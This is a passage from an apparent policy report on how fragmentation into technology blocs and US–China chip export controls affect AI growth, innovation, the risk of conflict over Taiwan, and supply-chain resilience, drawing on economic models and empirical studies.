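The studies above treat technology as ordinary traded goods plus the ideas inside them. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models AI directly. In the model, a country's gains depend on how much of its economy AI can affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. A split between blocs mainly affects access. Cerutti and colleagues expect rich countries to gain more than poor ones even if preparedness and access improve, so an open market would not close the gap by itself.

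*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how fragmentation changes the size of AI's benefits and who receives them, with particular attention to the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Only a few economies produce frontier AI, while the rest benefit by contributing to the supply chain or adopting the finished technology. Fragmentation slows the spread of these benefits by raising trade costs, restricting flows of data and technology, splitting up digital services and discouraging cross-border investment.

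Eichengreen and colleagues also conclude, more surprisingly, that a connector country could end up better off than it would be without fragmentation. In an open market, a data-centre operator in the Gulf competes for investment with operators everywhere else. Once the rivals stop dealing with each other directly, some of their business has to take another route, and a country with links to both can capture it. They present this as a possibility that depends on good preparation, local skills and low trade costs for AI goods.

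A connector country's gains also depend on the rival blocs tolerating its trade. Some of the business that enriches it is business one bloc is trying to stop, as Washington's new licence rules for Malaysia and Singapore show.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) quantifies a related argument about investment. Its model treats processor clusters, data centres and model weights as a separate kind of capital that countries trade. The cost of holding foreign assets rises with the political distance between two countries. In the model, when tension grows, investors pull money back from abroad, the exchange rate weakens and imported AI equipment becomes more expensive. Output falls while prices rise. Firms that borrow against their equipment then reach their credit limits and hire fewer people.

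The two economists measure losses as a share of lifetime consumption, so their results are not directly comparable with the GDP figures above. Moderate fragmentation, which they consider close to the level since 2022, costs 0.42 percent if AI mostly complements workers and up to 1.02 percent if it mostly replaces them. Extreme fragmentation costs about five times as much. Economies that lag in AI lose at least four times as much as the leaders, and the leading economy gains slightly in the mildest case. Within countries, the poorest fifth of households lose 1.25 percent and the richest fifth 0.5 percent, because poorer households depend more on wages.

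In this model, connector countries gain between 0.35 and 0.72 percent when fragmentation is moderate. The gain disappears when fragmentation becomes extreme, because connectors' own ties to both blocs then become costly too. The definition of a connector comes from *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and “Connector” Countries* (Aiyar and Ohnsorge, 2024), which finds that open, financially developed economies tend to be the best connected.

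Toledo and Montes-Rojas also propose a "Fragmented-AI Trilemma", in which an economy cannot run an independent monetary policy, direct AI investment to where it is most productive, and shield itself from geopolitical shocks all at once. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan weakens Brazil's currency and makes imported processors more expensive. Brazil's central bank could raise interest rates to support the currency, but the domestic economy might need lower ones. If it left rates alone, Brazilian AI projects would have to pay more for processors. The government could restrict the movement of capital to soften the shock, but this would also keep out money for good projects.

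The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Toledo and Montes-Rojas state an investment friction of 0.048 at extreme tension, but their formula and values for moderate tension imply about 0.019. The steep rise in losses may depend on which figure is right.

### What the models leave out

None of these models was built for a technology that might automate research. In Góes and Bekkers' model, people are the source of ideas, so the rate at which original ideas arrive grows in line with world population, by 1.18 percent a year. If AI systems did much of the research, the supply of ideas would depend on computing power, and a bloc with more chips could pull far ahead. In the earlier example, a split loses 31 percent of learning when the foreign supplier is four times as productive as home firms. If it were 20 times as productive, the loss would be 49 percent. Existing estimates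 of the cost to growth are therefore probably too low for whichever bloc falls behind. They could be too high or too low for the leading bloc, which would have little to learn from a weak rival but would miss more discoveries if the rival kept pace.

The models probably overstate the loss of knowledge in AI software. In Góes and Bekkers' model, ideas spread only through traded inputs, but AI ideas also move between blocs through published weights, research papers and distillation. Other omissions make the estimated losses too low. Neither Góes and Bekkers nor Cerdeiro and colleagues model the knowledge that multinational companies bring when they build factories abroad. Cerdeiro and colleagues also note that blocs may develop incompatible standards, which would make a split hard to reverse.

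The models also leave out industrial policy. A government that loses access to foreign chips can pay its own firms to develop replacements. If the firms succeed, output falls by less than the models predict, though the models also exclude the cost to taxpayers.

The IMF model assumes that every household and firm can foresee the future perfectly, but companies often learn of a new export rule when a supplier stops shipping, as some of TSMC's customers did in 2026. The model therefore understates short-run disruption, although the assumption matters less for the long-run figures.

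The largest omission is security. Cerdeiro and colleagues acknowledge that governments decouple mostly for non-economic reasons, but their model, like most of the others, assigns no value to a lower risk of war, coercion or catastrophe. Suppose that separating electronics alone cost 1 percent of income, and that a major war would destroy 20 percent of income. Separation would break even on average if it cut the probability of war by 5 percentage points. Full decoupling, at a cost of 10 percent, would have to cut it by 50 points, and it is hard to believe that any trade policy could do that.

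This omission overstates the cost of separation if separation reduces such risks, and understates it if separation increases them. Growth models also count every delay in AI development as a loss, though a delay could be worthwhile if it gave developers time to make a dangerous system safe. A percentage of income is a poor measure of a disaster that killed most of humanity, and even a small change in the probability of such a disaster would outweigh every growth estimate in this literature.

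## What have technology restrictions done to innovation?

The growth models rest on assumptions about how firms react to a barrier, but economists can also study what firms did after governments restricted technology. Companies that lose a supplier or a customer mostly do worse, and so do companies that rely on them. Local firms that can replace the missing goods tend to invent more. In Chinese AI, that pattern would hurt developers who need chips and create an opportunity for Huawei, which designs AI processors.

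### CoCom and the satellite rule

During the Cold War, the United States and its partners used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to deny advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc. The restrictions covered computers, and the Soviet Union responded mainly by copying. In the late 1960s its planners decided to clone IBM's System/360 mainframes instead of developing Soviet designs further. The first clones appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had moved on to its next line, and Soviet computing never caught up. CoCom was only part of the reason. Soviet factories also worked to a plan, faced no competition and had little incentive to improve their machines.

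Companies also evaded CoCom's restrictions. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of the rules. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that imported machine tools gave Soviet nuclear submarines quieter propellers, and that Washington's tighter controls then drove American toolmakers out of business. The claim about the toolmakers is too simple, since Japanese competitors were already taking their customers in the 1980s.

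In 1999 the United States began to license commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, after allegations that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. A European maker, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several on its own rockets. By the usual industry counts, American manufacturers' share of world satellite sales fell from well over half in the late 1990s to half or less a decade later. Critics blame the licensing rules for most of the decline, but the telecoms crash of the early 2000s also cut orders, and European makers were improving anyway. In 2013 Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to ordinary export controls.

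CoCom's restrictions applied to most of the countries that could have sold the Soviet Union good computers, but foreign customers could buy satellites elsewhere because the satellite rule applied only to the United States.

### The cost to American suppliers

The best evidence on today's controls comes from the Entity List, on which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names foreign organisations that need a licence, usually refused, to receive American technology. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) identifies 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS added to this or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 days of an announcement, the suppliers' share prices had fallen 2.5 percent further than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion.

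The economists then compared the affected suppliers' accounts with those of similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before the restriction to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their employment by 6.6 percent, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. These figures may slightly overstate the declines, because the comparison left out 17 suppliers whose share prices had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first one. Including them gave similar but less precise results.

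Suppliers also cut more ties than the law required. Compared with similar firms, they ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list 50 to 75 percent more often, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods to a listed one. Sullivan's "small yard" may therefore be considerably larger in practice than on paper. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years, contrary to what advocates of friend-shoring might have hoped.

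Lost sales may reduce innovation, but this is less certain. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues that they do, because a chipmaker must spread the fixed cost of design over fewer chips. Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and $100 to manufacture. If the company sells 10 million, each one costs $200 in total, but if it loses half its market, each costs $300. The company must then raise its price or spend less on the next design. Yet Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, though they did not measure research spending. The loss should also be smaller during an AI boom, when a chipmaker can more easily sell elsewhere the chips it cannot sell in China.

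*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar spillovers in a broader study of American exporters. After Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected firms sold less of the targeted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of their other products, exported less to other countries and had a lower average payroll. The paper also reports that the share of American exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024.

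Supporters of controls reply that the right measure is American firms' position relative to their competitors, not these losses. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a response to one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that a lost sale to Huawei matters less than a foreign supplier helping China reach the frontier, after which Chinese products could displace American ones worldwide. Crosignani and colleagues' results give this worry some support. Non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese firms earned more after the restrictions, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. Chinese companies also bought ASML's machines for years before the Dutch government restricted exports. The argument therefore justifies controls only if allies share them.

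### Chinese firms that lost access

Four studies of Chinese firms seem to contradict one another. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for Chinese innovation. In 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security drafted a rule to restrict 77 categories of dual-use goods going to China, but dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to the earlier average, and imports from other countries did not make up the difference. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent.

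The comparison is good but imperfect, because BIS kept the controls on the goods with the most military value, and Beijing may have been subsidising work on those anyway. However, the increase came mainly from firms that the state did not own, which is evidence against subsidies as the explanation.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. The study compared 182 listed firms with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality, though the most prolific inventors were less affected. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which may explain why the two studies disagree. The 2007 rule took away particular goods, while an Entity List designation also damages a firm's working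 relationships.

Using company accounts, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that being listed under the controls cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but did not push them towards insolvency. They could not see whether firms had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, so part of the decline may be business that was moved rather than lost. They also cite several studies in which listing increased patenting and R&D intensity (research spending as a share of sales). A rise in R&D intensity is weak evidence of innovation if sales have collapsed. For example, a firm that goes from spending 10 on research out of sales of 100 to spending 6 out of 42 has raised its intensity from 10 to 14 percent while cutting its research budget.

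In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) studied whole sectors instead of individual listed firms. The table shows their results beside the others. "Upstream" firms make or invent what the affected firms use.

| Study | Firms directly affected | Chinese firms upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Research spending up 49%; patents up 41% | Patents related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled |
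| Cao and colleagues | Patents down 9.9%; down 14% after adjusting for quality | Modest rise in patents |
| Han and colleagues | Weaker performance, which spread to firms downstream | Higher productivity and more high-quality innovations |
| Albertson and colleagues | Revenue down 58%; employment down 33% | Not measured |

The studies disagree about how innovation changed at the firms that lost access, but all three that covered upstream suppliers found more innovation among them. The quadrupling started from a low base, and the share of suppliers applying for any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Nearly all of this evidence predates the AI chip controls of October 2022. Han and colleagues' patent data, for instance, end in 2021.

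### Scientists and their collaborators

Governments can damage research without restricting any goods. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 and compared those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries.

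The scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive, mostly because other researchers cited their work less. Using an early version of the study, Times Higher Education's *China crackdown ‘hit US scientists’ research quality’* reported a 7 percent drop in citations and only a small effect on the number of papers. ABC 17 News later put the drop in citations at 10 percent. The decline was steepest in fields that had relied most on NIH money and Chinese partners. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford brief on the research, reported that in the more affected fields, the US and China also published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did.

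The pandemic may partly explain these results. China closed its borders in 2020, which could have hurt American scientists with partners there more than those with partners elsewhere, even without the NIH investigations. But the interviews suggest that the investigations themselves had an effect. Scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and that they had lost talented researchers and access to laboratories as a result.

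Other work that Cao and colleagues review suggests a wider change. The share of papers co-written by American and Chinese scientists grew for years but has fallen since 2018. Since 2016, Chinese scientists have become less likely to cite American papers than British ones, while American scientists cite Chinese work as much as before. AI researchers depend less than biologists on shared laboratories and can read each other's papers online, so the medical figures probably overstate what AI would lose from broken partnerships. But reading a rival's papers does not replace hiring the people who wrote them.

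### Did chip controls slow Chinese AI or build a rival industry?

Those who think the controls slowed Chinese AI can point to what developers have said and bought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, which few would have done if Huawei could have sold them enough good processors.

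Chinese-made AI chips were certainly in short supply in mid-2025. Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Washington later gave ByteDance and Tencent licences that were thought to allow about that many H200s between them. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

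The controls may have built a rival to Nvidia by giving Huawei more customers. While Chinese cloud companies could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to put up with a less capable local chip and its unfamiliar software. The controls left them without a better option, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve its next design. This fits the upstream results and James's judgement that Chinese chips had taken over the home market before the H200s arrived.

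That market share is weaker evidence than it looks. A local maker can dominate a market because foreign chips are unavailable, even if it supplies far less computing power than customers want. China might also have built the industry without the chip controls. Its government made information technology one of seven "strategic emerging industries" in 2012, a decade before the controls began. But Han and colleagues found that firms covered by that policy became more integrated with American technology, which suggests that subsidies alone were not pushing China to separate from it.

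The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the AI industry. Chinese AI developers lost compute, while Chinese chip designers gained a protected market. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly Chinese factories can turn new designs into large numbers of good chips, which requires advanced tools. If allied governments keep those tools out of China, the protected chipmakers will have customers but limited capacity. If the tools reach China despite the controls, the chip restrictions will have helped create a competitor. Selling older American chips to China gives developers more compute but takes customers from Huawei.

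The quality of Chinese models cannot settle how much the controls have held back their developers, because nobody can observe the models they would have built without controls. A strong model may mean that compute mattered less than Washington thought, but its developers might still have built a better one with more chips.

### Different approaches or the same work twice?

Separate blocs might help innovation by trying more approaches. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and has a 30 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. If two blocs run independent programmes using different methods, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 51 percent. That 21-point gain justifies the second $10 billion if a breakthrough is worth more than about $48 billion to the world. If both blocs use the same method and would succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 percent and the second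 $10 billion is wasted.

Patents offer some evidence of which case is more common. Han and colleagues treat two countries' technologies as decoupled when their patents rarely cite each other. In a 2022 draft, they estimated the effect of reversing all the integration between American and Chinese technology since 2000. Chinese firms would file 13.1 percent more patents a year later, but after two or three years their productivity would be 2.1 percent lower. American firms would see no detectable change in patenting or productivity, but they would lose market value, about half as much as Chinese firms. In a 2026 summary, Han, Jiang and Mei call the Chinese pattern "reinventing the wheel".

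The draft also found that when a field became more decoupled, China tended to depend more on American technology in that field two years later. The economists attribute this to isolated firms falling behind when a new wave of technology arrives and then having to import it. However, the 2026 summary describes some of the research by upstream firms as more original and oriented towards discovery, so not all the extra work is imitation.

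In AI, duplication is most expensive in hardware. Building a second set of chip factories to make much the same product as the first costs tens of billions of dollars. Models are cheaper to duplicate and easier to vary. Manchester students writing for the Internet Governance Project point out that language models, unlike operating systems, do not need to be compatible with one another, so two families of models can coexist without splitting the world's users. They still expect a deeper separation to slow both countries, because both would have to run parallel research and build duplicate infrastructure.

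DeepSeek is the best example of scarcity producing something new. It trained its V3 model on Nvidia's weakened H800 chips and published its methods for getting more work out of them, which developers everywhere could then use. But an open market can also support different approaches. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors in the same country as Nvidia. The stronger argument for separation is that a barrier can keep an unpopular approach alive until it becomes competitive, whereas buyers in an open market would have abandoned it for the leader.

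The world gains from that variety only if the results cross the border. Published papers and model weights spread many of them, but they don't spread what engineers learn by competing for the same customers. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) argues that American firms should stay partly because they learn about new technologies and trends there, and because Chinese companies would have more room to grow if they left.

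## Does economic interdependence make conflict less likely?

Liberal thinkers have long expected economic separation to make war more likely. If they are right, supporters of technology blocs who would accept slower growth in exchange for a lower risk of war would be making a bad bargain. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one needs to buy and the other needs to sell. The modern version of his argument is that war interrupts trade, so a government that trades heavily with a rival loses more by fighting it and has more reason to settle.

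The usual objection is that Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though each was among the other's best customers. One war cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, found no clear link between world trade and armed disputes from 1870 to 2001. Trade grew before 1914 amid many conflicts, trade and conflicts both collapsed between the wars, and after 1945 trade grew while conflicts became rarer.

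### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tried to look beyond single cases by comparing pairs of countries year by year to see whether those that trade more have fewer militarised disputes, which usually range from threats and shows of force to full war. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), Oneal and Russett found this to be true for 1950–1985, and found that a country's total trade also reduced its disputes. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they found that interdependence also reduced disputes over the longer period 1885–1992.

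Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 1870 to 1938 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Countries that made up a large part of each other's trade had more disputes, but those whose dependence was more equal had fewer. The main reason for the disagreement, according to Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, is that Oneal and Russett measured dependence by dividing the trade between two countries by GDP, while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. If half of a poor country's trade is with one neighbour, but all its trade comes to only 4 percent of its GDP, its dependence on that neighbour is 50 percent by Barbieri's measure and 2 percent by Oneal and Russett's.

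GDP is the better yardstick for the cost argument because it shows how much income a war would put at risk. Martin and colleagues also point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more and fight more, so omitting distance makes trade appear to increase conflict. Her period included only 14 wars. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered her and other critics with data for 1950–92 and again found that trade reduced conflict.

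Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, and his co-authors thought that both sides had concentrated on the wrong kind of economic tie. When they reran Oneal and Russett's tests with measures of monetary and financial links, most of those measures had significant effects, while the effect of trade became marginal or disappeared. Their explanation is that open markets help governments tell a serious threat from a bluff. A leader whose threats frighten investors damages the country's own economy by making them, so the other side has reason to take them seriously and negotiate. If Gartzke is right, limits on investment between the United States and China may endanger peace more than limits on chips. But capital also moved freely around Europe in 1914, so the outbreak of war that year is as hard to reconcile with his theory as with the older one about trade.

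### Trade with rivals and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues offer a reason why globalisation might not reduce the number of wars. In their model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. Each has a motive to exaggerate its prospects, and sometimes the bargaining fails. The chance that a dispute turns into fighting is:

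1 − (C/V)²

C is the combined loss from going to war instead of keeping the peace, and V measures how uncertain each government is about the other's prospects. If C is 90 percent of V, the chance of war is 19 percent, and it rises to 34 percent if C falls by a tenth. Trade between the two countries raises C because war would disrupt it, while trade with other countries lowers C because their goods would keep arriving.

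The economists tested this on disputes between 1950 and 2000. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated the chance of a military conflict in 2000 at 4.46 percent. Returning trade within each pair to its 1970 level would have raised the figure to 4.81 percent, while returning trade with everyone else to its 1970 level would have lowered it to 3.41 percent. Both changes together would have lowered it to 3.67 percent, so thirty years of globalisation had made conflict between these countries about a fifth more likely. The effect was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

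The harmful effect of wider trade held up in nearly all their tests, although it conflicts with Oneal and Russett's finding on total trade. The evidence for a benefit from trade within a pair was statistically weaker. Morelli and Sonno found firmer support for that benefit by combining the two effects into one measure, the share of two countries' imports that comes from each other. Pairs with a higher share had fewer disputes.

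This counts against technology blocs. A bloc's members buy less from the rival and more from one another, and in the model both changes make war with the rival more likely. Martin and colleagues expect regional trade agreements to calm relations within a region and possibly worsen them with other regions. In their model, if the world has only two coalitions, freer trade always makes war between them less likely, because neither could make up for lost trade by trading with third parties.

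Chip controls alone should hardly matter by this reckoning. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were a small part of US-China trade even before the company stopped its shipments, and the two countries are very far apart. But the model assumes that imports from one country can partly replace imports from another. Martin and colleagues warn that wider trade might have the opposite effect for goods that factories must use together. A chip factory with Japanese chemicals but no Dutch machines cannot make advanced chips, however many other suppliers it has.

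That result also depends on wars doing little damage to trade with third countries, as was true of most conflicts after 1945. But if Europe and Japan joined American sanctions in a war over Taiwan, China would lose trade with them too, which would raise the cost of attacking.

### The trade a country expects

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks that researchers should measure expected future trade rather than current trade. A government that depends on foreign goods will be cautious if it expects to keep receiving them. If it expects to be cut off, it may decide to fight while it is still strong.

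Suppose a government values peace with continued trade at 100, peace after a cut-off at 40 and war now at 60. If it thinks trade has an 80 percent chance of continuing, peace is worth 88 and it has no reason to fight. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, peace is worth only 52, and war looks better. The two countries may currently trade the same amount in both cases.

Japan is the main example in *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022). In the 1930s, Britain, France and the United States retreated into increasingly closed economic blocs, and Japan's leaders tried to secure markets and raw materials by force. That gave the Western powers more grounds to restrict trade. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

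Copeland's book examines 40 conflicts and crises among great powers between 1790 and 1991. By his count, interdependence mattered in 30 of them, and his theory fitted almost all of those, while the liberal theory fitted only a tenth of the cases. Morelli and Sonno object that this is unfair to the liberal theory, because if trade prevents wars, the evidence would lie in the peaceful years, and Copeland studied crises. Gartzke's review of the book objects that distinguishing present from future trade adds nothing, since the cost of a war always lies in the future. His logic is right, but Copeland's theory is still useful in practice because it directs attention to what Beijing expects, which trade statistics do not record.

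In August 2022, Copeland warned that China might attack Taiwan if it thought the United States was about to cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips. He advised Washington to promise that China could keep buying the chips, even if it could no longer buy the Dutch machines that make them. Two months later, the United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China, and it has since forced TSMC to halt some Chinese orders, but China has not attacked Taiwan.

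Four years of peace do not refute Copeland, since he was describing a risk, but the comparison with oil has weaknesses. Japan's navy was burning through its reserves in 1941, whereas an AI chip keeps working for years after a ban. China could still buy older chips, rent newer ones abroad and hope that Huawei would catch up. The danger in his theory would grow if those alternatives closed together, as the rule on rented compute and the bills before Congress could make them do. (A government that expected to lose a race in AI might reason in the same way.)

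### Surveillance and denial

States can also use interdependence as a weapon without going to war. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that the large networks that carry money, data and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which give lasting power to the states that control them. Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected these networks to have several centres and to become more even over time.

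A state can make a hub's operators reveal who is dealing with whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can issue the order. International banks send most of their payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. The United States and its allies can watch that traffic or exclude a country from it as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can obtain data from American companies without asking its allies, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut another state off.

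A chokepoint also has to be hard to replace. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the lead in a market. His examples are the dollar, which is used in almost 90 percent of foreign-exchange transactions, and Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips.

The AI stack meets these conditions unevenly. ASML has a monopoly but is based in the Netherlands, so Washington needs Dutch consent to deny its machines to China. American companies own many of the data centres that rent out compute, but BIS may lack the legal power to regulate those rentals. The chip tracking proposed in Congress would add surveillance to a system built to deny access.

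The United States had these weapons largely to itself for two decades. *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the country must now cope with other powers that have chokepoints of their own.

### The rare-earth dispute

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, industrial robots and missiles. China refines roughly 90 percent of them, according to Fishman, and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in steps to 145 percent. China retaliated with tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

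Exports of magnets to the United States fell steeply in April and May. Ford had to close its Chicago plant temporarily in May, according to *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary from the Finnish investment firm Evli. The controls also hit countries that had not raised tariffs. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies within weeks, and talk of cutting shifts at some electronics and defence factories.

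In May the two governments agreed to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days, but they were soon in dispute again. The United States complained that China was issuing rare-earth export licences too slowly, and restricted sales of chip-design software until July. In September it extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China responded in October by adding five more rare earths to its export controls and claiming authority over some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year.

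Mutual dependence therefore produced coercion first and restraint later. Years of it had not prevented the tariffs, and it restrained both governments only after each had shown that it could hurt the other. Evli attributes the first truce to the scale of the economic damage. The outcome also fits Barbieri's finding that equal dependence is safer than unequal dependence. Washington faced an opponent that could retaliate at once. Russia, by contrast, supplied about 40 percent of the European Union's gas before 2022, and Copeland argues that this encouraged Putin to expect a weak response to his invasion of Ukraine.

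The restraint has been shallow. Washington has added new controls and Beijing has extended its mineral pause by only two months, so neither side can be very confident of future supplies, and Copeland considers such doubt dangerous. Both are also trying to escape the dependence that produced the truce, the United States through Pax Silica and China by holding back imports of Nvidia's chips. The dispute is weaker evidence on whether interdependence prevents war, since neither government threatened force over rare earths.

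### Does chipmaking protect Taiwan?

A war between China and the United States would most likely start over Taiwan. Supporters of the "silicon shield" argument say that both countries need TSMC's factories too much to risk one. Others think the factories give China a reason to seize Taiwan. Copeland cites a prominent Chinese economist who said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

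Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree that the chip industry deters an attack on Taiwan, but they credit TSMC's foreign suppliers as much as TSMC. The company needs Dutch machines with German optics, mostly American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invader would therefore probably capture factories that soon stopped working. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be worth conquering, as Indonesia's oil fields were for Japan in the Second World War.

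That is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to obtain chips, but it is less reassuring if China wanted to deny them to the United States. Export controls already keep TSMC's best AI processors from Chinese buyers, so China would lose less by destroying the factories now than it would have before 2022. Pham and Scholten make a related point, that controls push China to replace foreign suppliers and so reduce what it would lose in a later war. A threat to cut off supplies also works only while China still receives them, and the Match Act could end some of ASML's remaining business there.

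Pham and Scholten therefore want narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They acknowledge that their case assumes the danger is spread over many years. They estimate that China will not have a working version of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machine before 2030. Someone who expects the danger to peak before then could reasonably prefer to limit the Chinese military's computing power now.

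The United States is paying to bring chipmaking home, with more than $50 billion provided through the CHIPS and Science Act. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Washington agreed to favourable tariffs for Taiwan alongside a $250 billion Taiwanese investment package and $250 billion in credit guarantees. The table shows how successfully moving chipmaking to the United States would affect each argument about Taiwan.

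| How chips might affect a decision over Taiwan | Effect of moving chipmaking to the United States |
|---|---|
| The United States defends Taiwan to protect its chip supply | Weaker, because it would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped |
| China holds back because war would cut off its own supply | Little direct change, because sanctions could stop sales from American factories too |
| China attacks to capture the factories | Weaker, because there would be less to capture |
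| China attacks to deny chips to the United States | Weaker, because American factories would keep running |

Moving chip production out of Taiwan thus removes part of the deterrent to a Chinese attack, but also leaves much less of the industry for China to capture. The net effect on the risk of war is probably smaller than either side implies, because chips are not the main reason for the conflict. Beijing had claimed Taiwan for almost four decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and Washington had supported the island for most of that time.

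The amount of production that moves also matters. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC factory in Arizona, which spreads the risk while the industry still relies on suppliers across allied countries. They oppose rebuilding the entire supply chain in the United States, which would leave Washington with less at stake in Taiwan and in the allies whose firms supply the industry.

The transition could also affect Beijing's timing. China would have reason to wait for the new factories to open if it wanted Taiwan for political reasons and expected American interest to fade, but it would have to act before then if it wanted to damage American AI. Messingschlager thinks the main danger is pressure that tests Taiwan's defenders without starting an invasion. The supply chain is less useful against such pressure, as Pham and Scholten concede, and a blockade could leave every factory intact.

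## Are regional supply chains more resilient than global ones?

An earthquake, a pandemic or a fire at one supplier could halt chip production, and advocates of regional supply chains cite these dangers as well as hostile governments. They call their goal resilience, which can mean that interruptions are rare, that they do little damage, or that nobody can cause one on purpose.

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want supply chains that are "diversified and trusted", according to the text in Tulsa Today. These aims can conflict when a product has only a few makers, because a government that excludes the untrusted ones has fewer to fall back on.

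### Two hubs, with and without trade

Suppose a production hub, a cluster of factories making some essential component, has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, and hubs fail independently. The table shows the risks a buyer faces each year under different supply arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing some or all supply | Chance of losing all supply | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
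| One hub serves the world | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two equal hubs trade freely | 3.96% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Two closed blocs have one hub each | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the hubs trade, buyers everywhere lose half their supply when one hub fails, and lose all of it only when both fail (a probability of 0.02 × 0.02). Interruptions become more common but much milder. This is usually better for buyers, because when chips are short they can give up the least valuable uses first. If losing half the supply does a quarter as much damage as losing all of it, trade roughly halves the average damage.

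A buyer in a closed bloc with one hub is no safer than if that hub were the only one in the world. A second hub in another bloc helps only if buyers can turn to it when their own hub fails. The risk of losing all supply falls quickly as a bloc gains hubs, and this would happen to a closed bloc with four only about once in six million years. Closing a bloc is therefore riskiest for products that few places can make.

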